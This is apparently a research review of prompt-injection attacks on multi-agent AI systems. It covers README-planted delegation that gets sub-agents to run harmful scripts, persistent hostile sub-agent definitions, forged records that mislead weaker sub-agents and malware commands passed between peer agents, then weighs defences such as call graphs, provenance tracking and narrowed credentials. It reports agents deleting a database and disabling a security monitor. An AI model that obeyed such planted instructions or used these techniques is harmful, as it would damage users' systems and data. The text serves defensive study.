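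The researchers wrote the attack code in ordinary, readable Python to rule out the possibility that a model complied only because the code was disguised. An agent could have seen the harm by reading the code, but it may have run it without reading it. The 13 objectives differ mainly in what the script does, so for an agent that runs the script without opening it, they are closer to 13 repetitions of the same test.

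As a baseline, the researchers tried three published injection methods that don't involve delegation. The first presented the harmful script as a required check. The second, from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), imitated the model's own reasoning. The third imitated the formatting that marks a user's message. The researchers tried each method ten times for each objective, and none of the attempts succeeded on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi.

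Delegation achieved all 13 objectives on every harness, also with up to ten attempts at each. In the table, "ordinary injection" gives the result for the most successful of the three baseline methods, and all figures are for full access.

| Harness | Model | Ordinary injection | Delegation | Attempts at delegation | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | about 41 | 31.7% |
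| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | about 21 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | about 21 | 61.7% |
| Kimi | Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | about 20 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | about 18 | 72.5% |

The baseline methods succeeded in nine of the 78 combinations of harness and objective. In the other 69, the attacker succeeded only through delegation. Three of the products can have a second model approve or block each action. With this automatic permission review switched on, the attacker still achieved all 13 objectives through delegation on each of the three.

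The large gap between the two columns may overstate what delegation contributes. Two of the baseline methods depend on forgery, which can reveal an attack. Kimi, for instance, identified the false formatting as the method of attack. (The paper's text says that every model also rejected the imitated reasoning, although its own table records four successes with it on Gemini CLI.) A fairer control would have put the delegation attack's plain set-up step in the README, with no forgery and no mention of sub-agents. The paired runs on Codex come close to this for one request. Without the same control for all 13 objectives, it is impossible to tell how many of the 69 successes needed a sub-agent rather than just a more ordinary-looking instruction.

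The table doesn't rank the products either. Each harness ran only one model, so Codex's 100% could reflect GPT-5.5, the way Codex handles sub-agents, or both. Claude Code also received a different version of the planted text from the other five harnesses, because its model was more likely to treat the usual version as suspicious. Its 31.7% and Codex's 100% are therefore rates for somewhat different attacks.

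### What the success rates count

"All 13 objectives" sounds like certainty, but each objective allowed up to ten tries. What a user would want to know is the chance that a single run goes wrong. Claude Code needed an average of 3.15 attempts per objective, and 13 × 3.15 is about 41, so the rate is:

13 successes / 41 attempts ≈ 31.7%

Codex needed only one attempt each time. The average of the six rates is:

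(31.7 + 100 + 61.7 + 61.7 + 64.9 + 72.5) / 6 ≈ 65%

Pooling the attempts instead gives 78 successes in about 134, or 58%. This is lower because Claude Code, the most resistant of the six, accounts for nearly a third of the attempts. Both averages depend on small samples. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47% against Claude Code, and as low as about 75% against Codex, where all 13 attempts succeeded.

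A modest rate per attempt is enough to produce a perfect score on objectives. At 31.7%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.317)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

The chance of reaching all 13 objectives this way is about 0.98¹³, or roughly three in four. So one should expect a full column of 13s even from a harness that resists the attack two times out of three.

An attacker's chance of success depends on how many people they can target. An attacker who gets one attempt at a particular programmer has about a one-in-three chance against this version of Claude Code with full access. An attacker who publishes a repository and needs only one victim among the first ten people to open it with the same setup has a 98% chance, provided the runs are independent. Both figures assume that a person has already decided to let an agent set up the attacker's project, and the study doesn't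 estimate how often that happens.

The paper's headline figure, 97.3%, is the success rate only among attempts in which the harness had already presented the attacker's task to a sub-agent as a user message. It averages nine configurations, six with full access and three with automatic review. The average combines two slightly different methods of calculation, but using either one throughout would change it little, to 96.1% or 97.9%.

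Leaving out the earlier step hides the most useful result in the data. Of the roughly 134 attempts with full access, 81 got as far as a sub-agent, and 78 of those succeeded:

134 attempts → 81 escalations → 78 successes

So 53 attempts failed before the task reached a sub-agent, and only three failed afterwards. On Claude Code, all 28 failures came before that point. Nearly all the failures happened because the main agent didn't delegate the task, and when it did, the sub-agent rarely stopped the attack.

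The three exceptions were on Gemini CLI, Kimi and OpenCode, where a sub-agent occasionally inspected the script and asked the user before going further. In one run on Claude Code, the sub-agent ran the script first, then warned that it had deleted the application's database and asked whether the user had intended this.

How readily agents delegate might explain some of the variation between products, but it is a poor guide to how well they resist attacks. An agent that rarely delegates on its own can still do so promptly when a README suggests it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents large review tasks with prompts that neither required nor forbade sub-agents. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable in 44, while Claude Opus 5 and the agents in Codex and Gemini CLI never did. Yet in the attack experiments, Codex delegated at the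 first attempt every time.

### Sub-agent definitions that stay installed

A delegated task ends when the sub-agent finishes. To get something that lasts, He and colleagues added a second stage, in which the script run by the sub-agent installed a hostile sub-agent definition in the harness. The definition took the name of a built-in sub-agent, and the script also changed the standing instructions so that the main agent would send routine work to it. Installation raises the attacker's instructions by two levels:

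⟨tool, c⟩ → installation → ⟨system-effective, c⟩

Later, the user asks for something ordinary, such as starting the project's server. The main agent delegates this to the planted sub-agent, which looks like its usual helper. The sub-agent edits the server's code so that starting the server also carries out the attack.

The researchers tested two kinds of definition. In one, the system prompt stated the harmful behaviour explicitly. In the other, the prompt referred to a separate script that contained the harmful behaviour.

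| Harness | Installation succeeded | Objectives reached, harm stated explicitly | Objectives reached, harm in a separate script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46.2% | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Codex | 100% | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Gemini CLI | 100% | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Qwen Code | 76.9% | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Kimi | 84.6% | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| OpenCode | 100% | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

The installation rates for Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code come from runs with automatic review. The other three rates and all the objective counts come from runs with full access. The percentages below 100 match 6, 10 and 11 successes out of 13, so each rate probably comes from only 13 trials.

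The paper also reports an average success rate of 80.3% for this form of the attack, calculated per attempt on definitions that refer to a separate script. This average must exclude the installation stage, because the Claude Code rates included in it are well above the 46.2% of trials in which installation worked. The success rate for the whole chain is the installation rate multiplied by the second-stage rate. On Kimi, installation worked in 84.6% of trials and the later attack succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts (86.7%), so the whole chain would succeed about 73% of the time. On Claude Code, it can succeed at most 46.2% of the time. Claude Code's second-stage rate with full access is 86.7% in the paper's table but 100% in its text.

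The explicit definitions are the more informative test, because the sub-agent could read in its instructions what it was about to do. OpenCode, running DeepSeek's model, followed them for every objective, and in one case it gave no warning before adding code that disabled a security monitor. Claude Code refused every time, treating the change as unrelated to starting a server, but it didn't call the instruction malicious.

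In Gemini CLI, a higher instruction level did not always give the attacker more control. Ordinary injection through the README reached seven objectives and the explicit, system-level sub-agent definition reached eight, but only five were the same. The definition failed to run a downloaded program or open a remote shell, both of which ordinary injection had done. The tasks weren't identical, because the planted sub-agent had to write harmful code into the server, whereas the earlier attack only needed an existing script to be executed, but the failures still suggest that success depends on more than an instruction's authority.

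Installing the agent definition gives the attacker less than the word "system" suggests, because the installer is itself a program running with the user's rights. Anyone who can get it to run has already crossed the main security boundary and could install ordinary malware instead. The definition does add persistence in a form that looks like configuration, and it works through code the user's own agent writes. A person who removed the attacker's repository and checked the machine for suspicious programs might well leave behind a text file describing a helper agent. This attack is also the closest anyone has come to testing DeepMind's poisoned critic, though the planted agent here starts servers and doesn't review code.

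An attacker might not need the installer, because a hostile definition can also arrive with the repository. He et al. excluded this case because such a definition enters at the system-effective level from the start, so nothing escalates. It is still a risk to the person opening the repository. According to Anthropic, Claude Code detects a new or edited definition within a few seconds and loads it without a restart, as long as the definitions folder existed when the session began.

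### The user label or the missing context

He et al. attribute the effect to the label, which fits the paired runs on Codex. But delegation also changes the information the sub-agent has.

An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent sees only its brief, which may leave out the README and any doubts the main agent had. Information also gets lost this way without an attacker. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examines search systems in which one model plans and another looks things up, and finds that important information, such as the failure of a search, can disappear unless one model explicitly passes it to the other. A sub-agent told to run a set-up script might therefore comply because the request looks like a user's, or because nothing in its brief shows that a stranger wrote it, and it would behave the same way in both cases.

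Separating these explanations would take experiments that change the label and the context one at a time. One experiment would give a sub-agent the brief as a user message, along with the parent's full conversation. The brief would still have a high-authority label, but the sub-agent could see where it came from. Another would start a sub-agent with an empty context and deliver the same words as the contents of a file. If the label is decisive, the first sub-agent should still obey and the second should hesitate. If missing context is decisive, the results should be reversed. The paper includes neither experiment, so it doesn't separate the two explanations.

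The paper also reports attacks that involve no new sub-agent. Codex has a feature for persistent goals, in which the harness repeats a stored goal as a user message on later turns until the agent finishes or gives up. When planted text led the agent to store the attacker's task as a goal, the attack reached all 13 objectives with full access. Attacks using scheduled tasks in Claude Code, where the harness sends a stored prompt back to the agent at a set time, also reached all 13. These results favour the label as the explanation, because the text succeeds without moving to a separate agent that has never seen the repository. They aren't conclusive, since the paper gives no success rates per attempt for them, and an agent may also be inclined to carry on with a goal it has recorded itself.

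The installed definitions suggest the opposite, at least for Claude Code. It reached none of the objectives when the prompt stated the harm, and all of them when the harm was in a separate script. Both kinds of definition entered at the same system-effective level, so the difference comes from what the model could see without looking further. On OpenCode, the explicit instruction was enough by itself, so the relative importance of authority and ignorance probably differs between models.

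*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gives further reasons for caution about the label. The study tested 14 open-weight models on harmless conflicts, such as two instructions that name different files to write to. It kept the words fixed and varied the message's role, its position and the description attached to it. When the task was to choose a tool or write a file, the models followed an operator's policy over the conflicting instruction less often when the policy came first in the real system or developer message, which is the higher role, than when it came first as a labelled user message. This happened with every model, with reasoning on or off, and the gap ranged from about 6 to 49 percentage points.

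Position also mattered a great deal. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time, but that advantage shrank or reversed when the instructions were in separate messages. Every Qwen 3 model then mostly followed the later message. This would favor a sub-agent's brief, which arrives last, often as the only request in the conversation. Laddha and colleagues didn't test attacks or any of the six models in the coding study, so their results can't settle whether position had this effect there. But they do show that a test would need to control for the absence of competing instructions in a fresh context, as well as the absence of information about the task's origin.

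Ye and colleagues argue that models recognise a speaker mostly by style. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to estimate which role the model assigned to each piece of text. In one open model, gpt-oss-20b, the classifier scored text written in the style of the model's own reasoning as 85% reasoning, even when it was labelled as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

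If models respond more to a text's style than to its label, the main agent may help the attacker by rewriting a line from a stranger's file as a short, clear request like those users make. The coding study complicates this explanation. Imitating the model's reasoning did not work on Codex, although Ye and colleagues had used the same technique to hijack agents in 56–70% of attempts on earlier OpenAI models. They suggest that a model may resist an attack either because it identifies where the text came from or because it has learned to recognise that type of attack, which could explain the change. If GPT-5.5 has learned to recognise the attack type, it would detect forged reasoning but not a plain brief. Delegation would then succeed because the request resembles no known attack, and neither the label nor the missing context would fully explain the result.

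The fix depends on the answer. If the label is the cause, a harness should record that a task originated in a file and show this to the sub-agent. If the sub-agent needs the surrounding conversation, a fork would help, since it starts with a copy of everything the parent has read. Since version 2.1.302, Claude can start forks in applications built on Claude Code's software kit without special configuration. But *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu, 2026) compared sub-agents that inherit the whole conversation with ones that start fresh, and found that inheritance harmed some smaller models, which acted on conclusions their parent had since abandoned even when the evidence in front of them contained the right answer. A fork would also carry the planted text into the sub-agent, along with the clues to its origin.

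### Responses from vendors

He and colleagues do not report disclosing their findings to the six products' makers or receiving replies from them. The closest vendor responses are to overlapping attacks in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, by Li and four colleagues, which covers the same six products and six others. Li and colleagues reported their findings to every vendor or maintainer. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged them, and the makers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions intended to reduce the threat. He and colleagues tested later versions of Codex and Gemini CLI than Li and colleagues did, but neither paper establishes whether those versions already contained the changes, so it is unclear whether the changes work against delegation.

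Anthropic has changed how Claude Code handles sub-agents, but hasn't linked the changes to this study. Since version 2.1.210, the one He and colleagues tested, Claude Code has scanned a sub-agent's final message for text that imitates the harness or mentions permission settings, and it warns the main agent about what it finds. The scan protects the main agent from its sub-agents, but it doesn't cover the attack in the study, which passes from the main agent to the sub-agent through the brief.

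Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. When Claude Code runs Opus 5 with its standard system prompt, it adds an instruction not to use sub-agents unless asked. This would explain why Opus 5 never delegated in the review tasks, if those runs used that prompt. The instruction might also make the attack less successful, because almost all the failures in the study occurred when the main agent didn't delegate the task. But Anthropic says the instruction only steers the model, and Opus 5 might treat a README's suggestion to delegate as a request from the user. He and colleagues tested Opus 4.8, so their results don't show whether Opus 5 would do this.

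## Whether delegation itself or a weaker sub-agent causes the failure

The coding-agent experiments left open whether a sub-agent obeys a planted task because the task carries a user label or because the sub-agent can't see where it came from. The sub-agent might also fail because it is a weaker model. Developers often give the reading to a cheaper model, which may miss a fraud the orchestrator would catch. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, argue that this weakness, not delegation itself, causes the failure. Their attacker tries to make the system return a false answer by planting false records instead of commands, and gains no new rights.

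### Forged records in a file store

Each of the 180 test items pairs a short piece of fiction with a question that has two possible answers, such as which of two characters designed a treaty. The facts are invented, so a model can't answer from memory. The genuine record sits in a folder of similar files, and the attacker adds a forgery that supports the wrong answer. Every standard forgery has two flaws that a careful reader could notice. It is dated earlier than the record it claims to correct, and it lacks the accession line, a catalogue entry that all the genuine records have.

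Wang and Mannby count harmful revisions, in which an agent answers correctly when working alone and without a forged record, but gives the attacker's answer once the forged record reaches it. This excludes questions the agent would have got wrong anyway. The count can still include changes due to chance, because when the researchers measured the same fact twice, the results disagreed 13% of the time.

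In Claude Code, Opus 5 was the orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 the sub-agent. In Codex, GPT-5.6-sol delegated to the cheaper GPT-5.6-terra. The researchers also wrote a small harness in which they could control everything. The forgeries were a notice correcting the earlier record, a note signed by a senior archivist, several later sources repeating the false reading, and a combination of all three. The table shows harmful revisions, and a dash marks a condition the researchers didn't run.

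| Harness | Forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Delegated to weaker model | Delegated to same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Archivist's note | 1/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code | Combination | 1/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code | Correction notice | 31/180 | – | 128/180 | – |
| Codex | Archivist's note | 0/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
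| Codex | Combination | 99/180 | – | 122/180 | – |
| Codex | Correction notice | 172/180 | – | 180/180 | – |
| Codex | Repetition | 0/180 | – | 0/180 | – |
| Researchers' own | Combination | 27/180 | – | 149/180 | – |
| Researchers' own | Repetition | 0/540 | – | 553/900 | 11/540 |

The abstract gives the orchestrators' own error rate as almost zero in over 1,000 trials, but that figure (2 in 1,080) comes from only four of the nine rows. Across all nine, orchestrators reading alone adopted the forgery in 331 of 1,980 trials (17%), and Codex nearly always accepted the correction notice. When the researchers removed the notice's two flaws, Opus 5 accepted it in 175 of 180 trials. Delegation therefore makes a large difference only when the orchestrator would catch the forgery and the sub-agent would miss it.

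### A clean store and an equal sub-agent

Delegation might cause errors without an attacker if facts got garbled on the way back. To test this, Wang and Mannby repeated the delegated runs on a store with no forgery. Neither product made an error on the 180 facts.

They then put the forgery back and used the orchestrator's own model as the sub-agent. Harmful revisions almost disappeared, as the last column shows. Both conditions used delegation and differed only in the sub-agent's model, so they conclude that the weaker model causes the failure. Results from their own harness are consistent with this. With GPT-4o-mini as the sub-agent, the system failed on 98 of 180 facts when Opus 4.6 was the orchestrator and 97 when Sonnet 4.6 was.

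The controls show that the forgeries worked only when a weak model read them. But that model also fails when it works alone. Delegation matters here because it gives the reading to the weak model, but it did no more harm than letting that model answer by itself. In Claude Code, delegation cut failures on the combined forgery from 136 to 75. The paper's title is too pessimistic about that case, because the system was much safer than its weakest agent.

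Some of the supporting claims are less certain. The paper states that harm rises steadily as the sub-agent gets weaker, but the worst result came from gpt-oss-20b, which is more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo by most measures. Hu says mid-capability sub-agents trust outdated inherited context too much, which is another reason not to expect a steady trend. The "same tier" control also uses the identical model, so it doesn't show how an equally strong model from another company would behave.

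The researchers also forced the delegation. They took away Opus 5's file tools, so it couldn't open the record even if the report looked odd. They told Codex to delegate and checked that it had. In ordinary use, an orchestrator could open the record itself, and one instructed to do so made no errors in 40 trials.

An orchestrator normally asks its sub-agent to summarise what the store contains, while an agent working alone must choose between two named answers. Wang and Mannby designed a third control that gives both the same wording. They could run it only in their own harness, and they report no figures for it.

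### Evidence that doesn't reach the orchestrator

In Claude Code, the researchers could read the sub-agent's reports. With the combined forgery, Opus 5 pointed out the missing accession line every time it opened the file itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned the missing line in only 96 of 180 runs. The system gave the false answer in 21 of those 96 runs (22%) and in 54 of the 84 runs where the report didn't mention it (64%).

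This suggests that lost context caused many of the failures, but not all of them. Opus 5 accepted the claim in more than a fifth of the runs where it had received the warning, compared with one in 180 runs when it read the record itself. The pattern also did not repeat with the archivist's note, where reports that kept the warning were not significantly safer.

Another possibility is that delegating leaves the orchestrator without an occasion to check claims itself. Opus 5 took an average of 6.3 turns with tools when it searched for itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, since delegating changes both how long the orchestrator works and what it looks at. It would fit their finding that the attack didn't carry over to a code repository, where a single search is enough to check a claim.

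A simulated chain better isolates the effect of losing evidence. An attacker misled a worker model, which reported to a stronger model, the aggregator. When the aggregators saw only the report and not the source, the five tested, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5, repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. This is weak evidence about their judgement, because a model that has only a false report can hardly give any other answer. When the researchers also supplied the source, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials, even though the workers were still wrong, so the aggregator's strength helped only when it could check the report.

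Which model is weaker also depends on how the false claim is presented. In another simulated test, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted a forged document every time but never accepted another agent's unsupported assertion. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted the document 25% of the time and the assertion 58% of the time. Across 18 models, those that resisted one tended to accept the other (a rank correlation of −0.76). An orchestrator that rejects another agent's assertion may therefore still accept the same false claim when it is presented as evidence.

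### Commands from a peer agent

Wang and Mannby study false answers passed up to an orchestrator, while *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) studies commands that one agent passes to another. The paper has since appeared in the 2026 workshop proceedings of ARES, a security conference. The latest version tests 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

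The researchers tried to get each model to install malware that would let an attacker control the computer. They either sent the instruction as a user's message or hid it in a document that the agent retrieved. In the peer version, one agent read the hidden text but couldn't use a command line, so it passed the command to a second agent that could.

| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once | Share of model and prompt combinations that worked |
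|---|---|---|
| User's message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | about 74% |
| Hidden in a document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | about 58% |
| Passed on by another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | about 81% |

The middle column shows the paper's reported percentages. They count a model as vulnerable if any of six prompts worked in up to three runs each, so one success in as many as 18 attempts is enough. The last column, calculated from the paper's detailed results, counts each model-prompt pair separately. By that measure, the peer route is still the most effective, but it leads a direct message by only about seven points.

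Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models which resist a direct injection will carry out the same command for a peer, but only one model, Llama 4, resisted every direct message in their tests. Their results better support a contrast between documents and peer agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 never ran malware from a document, but Gemini and Llama 3.3 obeyed another agent on five of the six prompts, and Llama 4 did on four. Claude 4 Opus ran malware from a document on one prompt and for another agent on five.

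They attribute this to trust between agents and say that their design isolates it. But the design changed other things besides the sender. The original prompts were crude, with odd spellings, capital letters and demands to act without asking, while the second agent received only the bare command. Its system prompt also told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations. A model might refuse the original prompt because it looks like an attack, but accept the bare command as a routine task.

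One of the researchers' tests shows that models don't obey peers unconditionally. They gave three models a tool that was meant only to check whether another computer responds, and attached the malicious command to the computer's address. The attack worked through direct messages and documents but failed through a peer, because the second agent kept the address and dropped the command. With a more flexible tool, the peer attack worked again on all three models.

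### Whether the two findings conflict

The results are compatible because in both studies, the agent that makes the final decision hasn't seen the text that would have given the attack away. Opus 5 gets a summary that doesn't show that the accession line is missing, and the agent with the command line gets a command without the suspicious message around it. In Wang and Mannby's same-model control, a strong model can read the forgery itself, whereas Lupinacci and colleagues use strong models at a later step, where they have only a request to judge.

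Judging a command also differs from spotting a false answer, which somebody can check against a genuine record. A command isn't true or false, so the agent has to decide whether it is harmful and whether anyone authorised it. A stronger model may do no better at this if it has no information about where the command came from.

The broader conclusions do conflict. Weakness is not the only cause, because these attacks also succeed against systems built from equally strong agents. The false error messages worked on systems that ran GPT-4o throughout, and in the paired runs that He and colleagues report, GPT-5.5 started a server for a delegated request after refusing a direct one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, a defence meant to stop untrusted data from changing an agent's plan. Each agent was secure by itself, but text planted in a database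 redirected the system by changing the plan of the agent that sent notifications, so the system was less safe than its weakest agent.

Teams can also become less safe without an attacker. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), either one agent or a team of nine built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Every agent in a team ran the same model. Teams missed more cases than single agents. The gap was largest for the most capable model, Mythos Preview, at about 59 percentage points, but on another task that model had the smallest gap. Agents in teams often kept to their own part of the work and didn't address problems elsewhere, which a stronger model doesn't necessarily fix.

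Wang and Mannby gave models the same false report in identical wording by two routes. Models accepted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it came as a sub-agent's tool result, but in only 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a message from a peer. The route therefore matters, but a general trust in peers doesn't fit the evidence either, because a message from another agent isn't always more persuasive.

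### An experiment to separate the causes

As with the coding agents, an experiment would have to vary the apparent source of the message and whether the model can see the original document. It would also have to vary the strength of the model that decides. Two settings for each make eight conditions. If F is the failure rate, the effect of weakness for a given source and context is:

F(weak, source, context) − F(strong, source, context)

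The effects of source and context are likewise differences between conditions, with the other two factors held fixed. The researchers would need to run all eight conditions twice, once with a false claim and once with a harmful command, because each existing study covers only one of these.

The message has to be identical in every condition, so an agent can't write a new one each time. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) handles this by running the first agents once and saving their message. The next agent then receives the real message, a neutral one in the same format, or nothing. In four-agent teams, the final agent broke a policy in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the neutral one and 1.0% with none. The effect depended strongly on whether the message recommended a check or immediate action.

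In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that when the system misstated which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 74.6% of tasks, up from 25.9%. The share of tasks in which that response determined what the system did rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. Labels may therefore affect which sub-agent an orchestrator consults more than whether it relies on the response. The proposed experiment should fix the choice of sub-agent in advance so that it measures only reliance.

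Experiments also need to control for access to tools. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, placed identical malicious instructions in different parts of a model's context. Making tools available raised one model's compliance with the instructions in a user's message from 16.0% to 83.7%. With the tools held constant, models trained for agent work followed 53.3% of instructions in a tool's description and 6.7% of those in its output. If only the peer agent in an experiment had a command line, researchers could easily mistake the effect of having tools for trust.

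A separate test should measure each model's strength by how often it catches the forgery alone, and the strong group should include models from several companies. Two more conditions could be added, one requiring a single look at the genuine record and one forbidding it. Wang and Mannby propose this test for their hypothesis about checking but haven't run it.

If a sub-agent's weakness alone explained the failure, strong models should resist in all their conditions. For false claims, the aggregator results suggest that both delegation and weakness matter, since strength helps a model that can see the document but does little for one that can't. For commands, nobody has yet shown whether a strong model that could see the original document would refuse its peer's commands.

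## Limiting which agents may be called and with what rights

Suppose an email assistant has an orchestrator, an agent that reads mail and an agent that runs code. A user asks it to summarise the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, claims to be in a format that can't be read until the code-running agent runs an attached script. The mail agent reports this to the orchestrator, which is trying to finish the summary and prepares to send the script to the code-running agent.

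Developers can stop this attack in four ways. They can fix the permitted calls before the assistant opens any mail, keep a record that the script came from a stranger, withhold the right to run code, or have the assistant ask the user first. Each can work even if the orchestrator treats the message as genuine. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, argue that a defence should hold even when an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes.

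### Fixing the calls before the assistant reads the mail

*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha et al., 2025) introduces ControlValve, which adapts control-flow integrity, a defence against hijacked programs, to calls between agents. In ordinary programs, control-flow integrity software works out in advance which jumps a program may legitimately make, then blocks any other jump while the program runs. ControlValve does the same with the calls that agents make to each other.

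*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes its two stages. In the planning stage, a language model uses only trusted information to write a graph of permitted calls, G, and a rule in ordinary language for each call. During the run, software checks whether the graph contains the call, and a language model then judges whether the content and context satisfy the rule. A call from agent *a* to agent *b* goes ahead only if:

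(a → b) ∈ G and judge(rule(a → b), content, context) = permit

To summarise mail, the orchestrator only needs to call the mail agent and get an answer. A call to the code runner isn't in the graph of allowed calls, so the software check rejects it however the stranger words the message.

The protection is weaker if the user also asks for a total of the attached invoices. The graph then has to include the code runner, and only the rule and the model that applies it can stop the stranger's script. A rule that allows code "when an attachment needs processing" would let the script through. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* identifies overly loose rules as the main limitation, because the gap they leave lasts for the whole task. The model that applies the rule may also have to read text that the attacker wrote.

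A fixed graph does not prevent harm that follows a permitted path, such as a false summary from the mail agent or the reply in OpenAI's self-copying email example.

The planner must also distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. In the Gemini attack, the hostile meeting title stayed in the conversation until the user said "thanks". A planner that then built a new graph from the whole conversation would also read the title, so it should work from the user's own messages. In a team, a request that one agent treats as trusted may come from another agent's compromised output, as in the attack in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*

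This protection takes away some of the assistant's ability to recover from problems. Some attachments do need unpacking, and an assistant without that step in its graph has to stop and tell the user. The loss is greater for systems like Anthropic's research agent, which decides what sub-agents to create after it has started reading. A graph could still let its lead agent create only search agents, which would keep most of its flexibility while ruling out a code runner.

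### Recording where an instruction came from

The record of origin that Trail of Bits recommends can help when the code runner is on the permitted list. If the script stays marked as coming from a stranger, a fixed rule can block it while still allowing code that the user asks for.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, use a similar example to explain their system, SEAgent. A user asks a text-message agent to read a new message, which contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. SEAgent keeps a graph of who has called whom and where data has flowed. The graph first links the user to the text-message agent, then adds a link to the settings agent when the text-message agent forwards the request. SEAgent also gives agents security labels, including one for integrity with the values "trusted" and "unfiltered".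 Access rules can therefore depend on both how a request arrived and which agent made it.

Tracking where an instruction came from is difficult because models rewrite what they read. If the orchestrator turns the stranger's suggestion into a brief in its own words, software can't tell which part of the context prompted the brief. A cautious system would treat everything the orchestrator writes after reading the message as if the stranger had written it. But the assistant would then also refuse when the user asks it to run a calculation on figures that an accountant has emailed. A system that tracks only copied text would allow the calculation, but it would also allow the attack if a model paraphrased the stranger's message.

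Dantuluri and Sundi want every right an agent uses to be traceable to a person's grant. Such a record would help investigators after an attack, but it wouldn't show what prompted an action. In the email attack, it could accurately show that the user authorised the orchestrator, which called the mail agent and then the code runner, without showing that the idea of running code came from a stranger.

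### Narrowing rights at each delegation

With narrowed rights, the code runner may receive the script and even try to run it, but it can't. The user's request for a summary grants the right to read mail, and each delegation can pass on only some or all of the rights it received:

rights(code runner) ⊆ rights(orchestrator) ⊆ rights(user's request) = {read mail}

This resembles the capability registry proposed for OpenClaw, except that the limit depends on the user's request instead of the sub-agent's role. Dantuluri and Sundi list eight requirements for such a system and check four widely used products against them. They ran a scripted agent in the toolkit LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. By default, the three toolkits meet none of the requirements. The table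 shows their findings for MCP.

| Requirement | What it means | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Every right leads back to a person's grant | Partly |
| Narrowing | A delegation can remove rights but never add them | No |
| Bound credentials | A stolen credential doesn't work for another program | Partly |
| Short lifetimes | Credentials soon expire | Yes |
| Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Partly |
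| Revocation | Cancelling a right takes effect quickly everywhere | Partly |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its delegations | No |
| Enforcement outside the model | Ordinary software decides what an agent may do | Partly |

The MCP column is somewhat uncertain because it doesn't fully match a second table in the same paper, which compares standards. That table marks MCP as failing on rotation and revocation and partly meeting the audit requirement. Both tables show that MCP lacks narrowing, the requirement that matters most for the email assistant.

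The gap is in the toolkits' defaults. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three toolkits is presented as an authorisation system, and that developers can add their own checks. But developers may not do so. The paper cites a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication, which every later check depends on.

To fill the gap, the researchers built a broker, a program that sits between agents and their tools. To delegate, an agent asks the broker for a new credential. The broker limits the credential to the sub-task, sets it to expire soon and ties it to the agent that will use it. The broker then checks the credential at every tool call, without consulting a model.

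The broker stopped all four attacks tested: a confused deputy, a stolen credential, an attempt to gain extra rights through planted text, and a compromised sub-agent. It also rejected all 200,000 forged credentials. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 of the 8,100 possible actions, compared with all of them when agents passed on a broad credential. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

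These results show that the broker enforces the limits it receives. The 1.5 actions were the sub-task itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether anyone can choose limits this tight for real work. The tests used no live model, so they don't show how many legitimate tasks would fail. Both researchers work at VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

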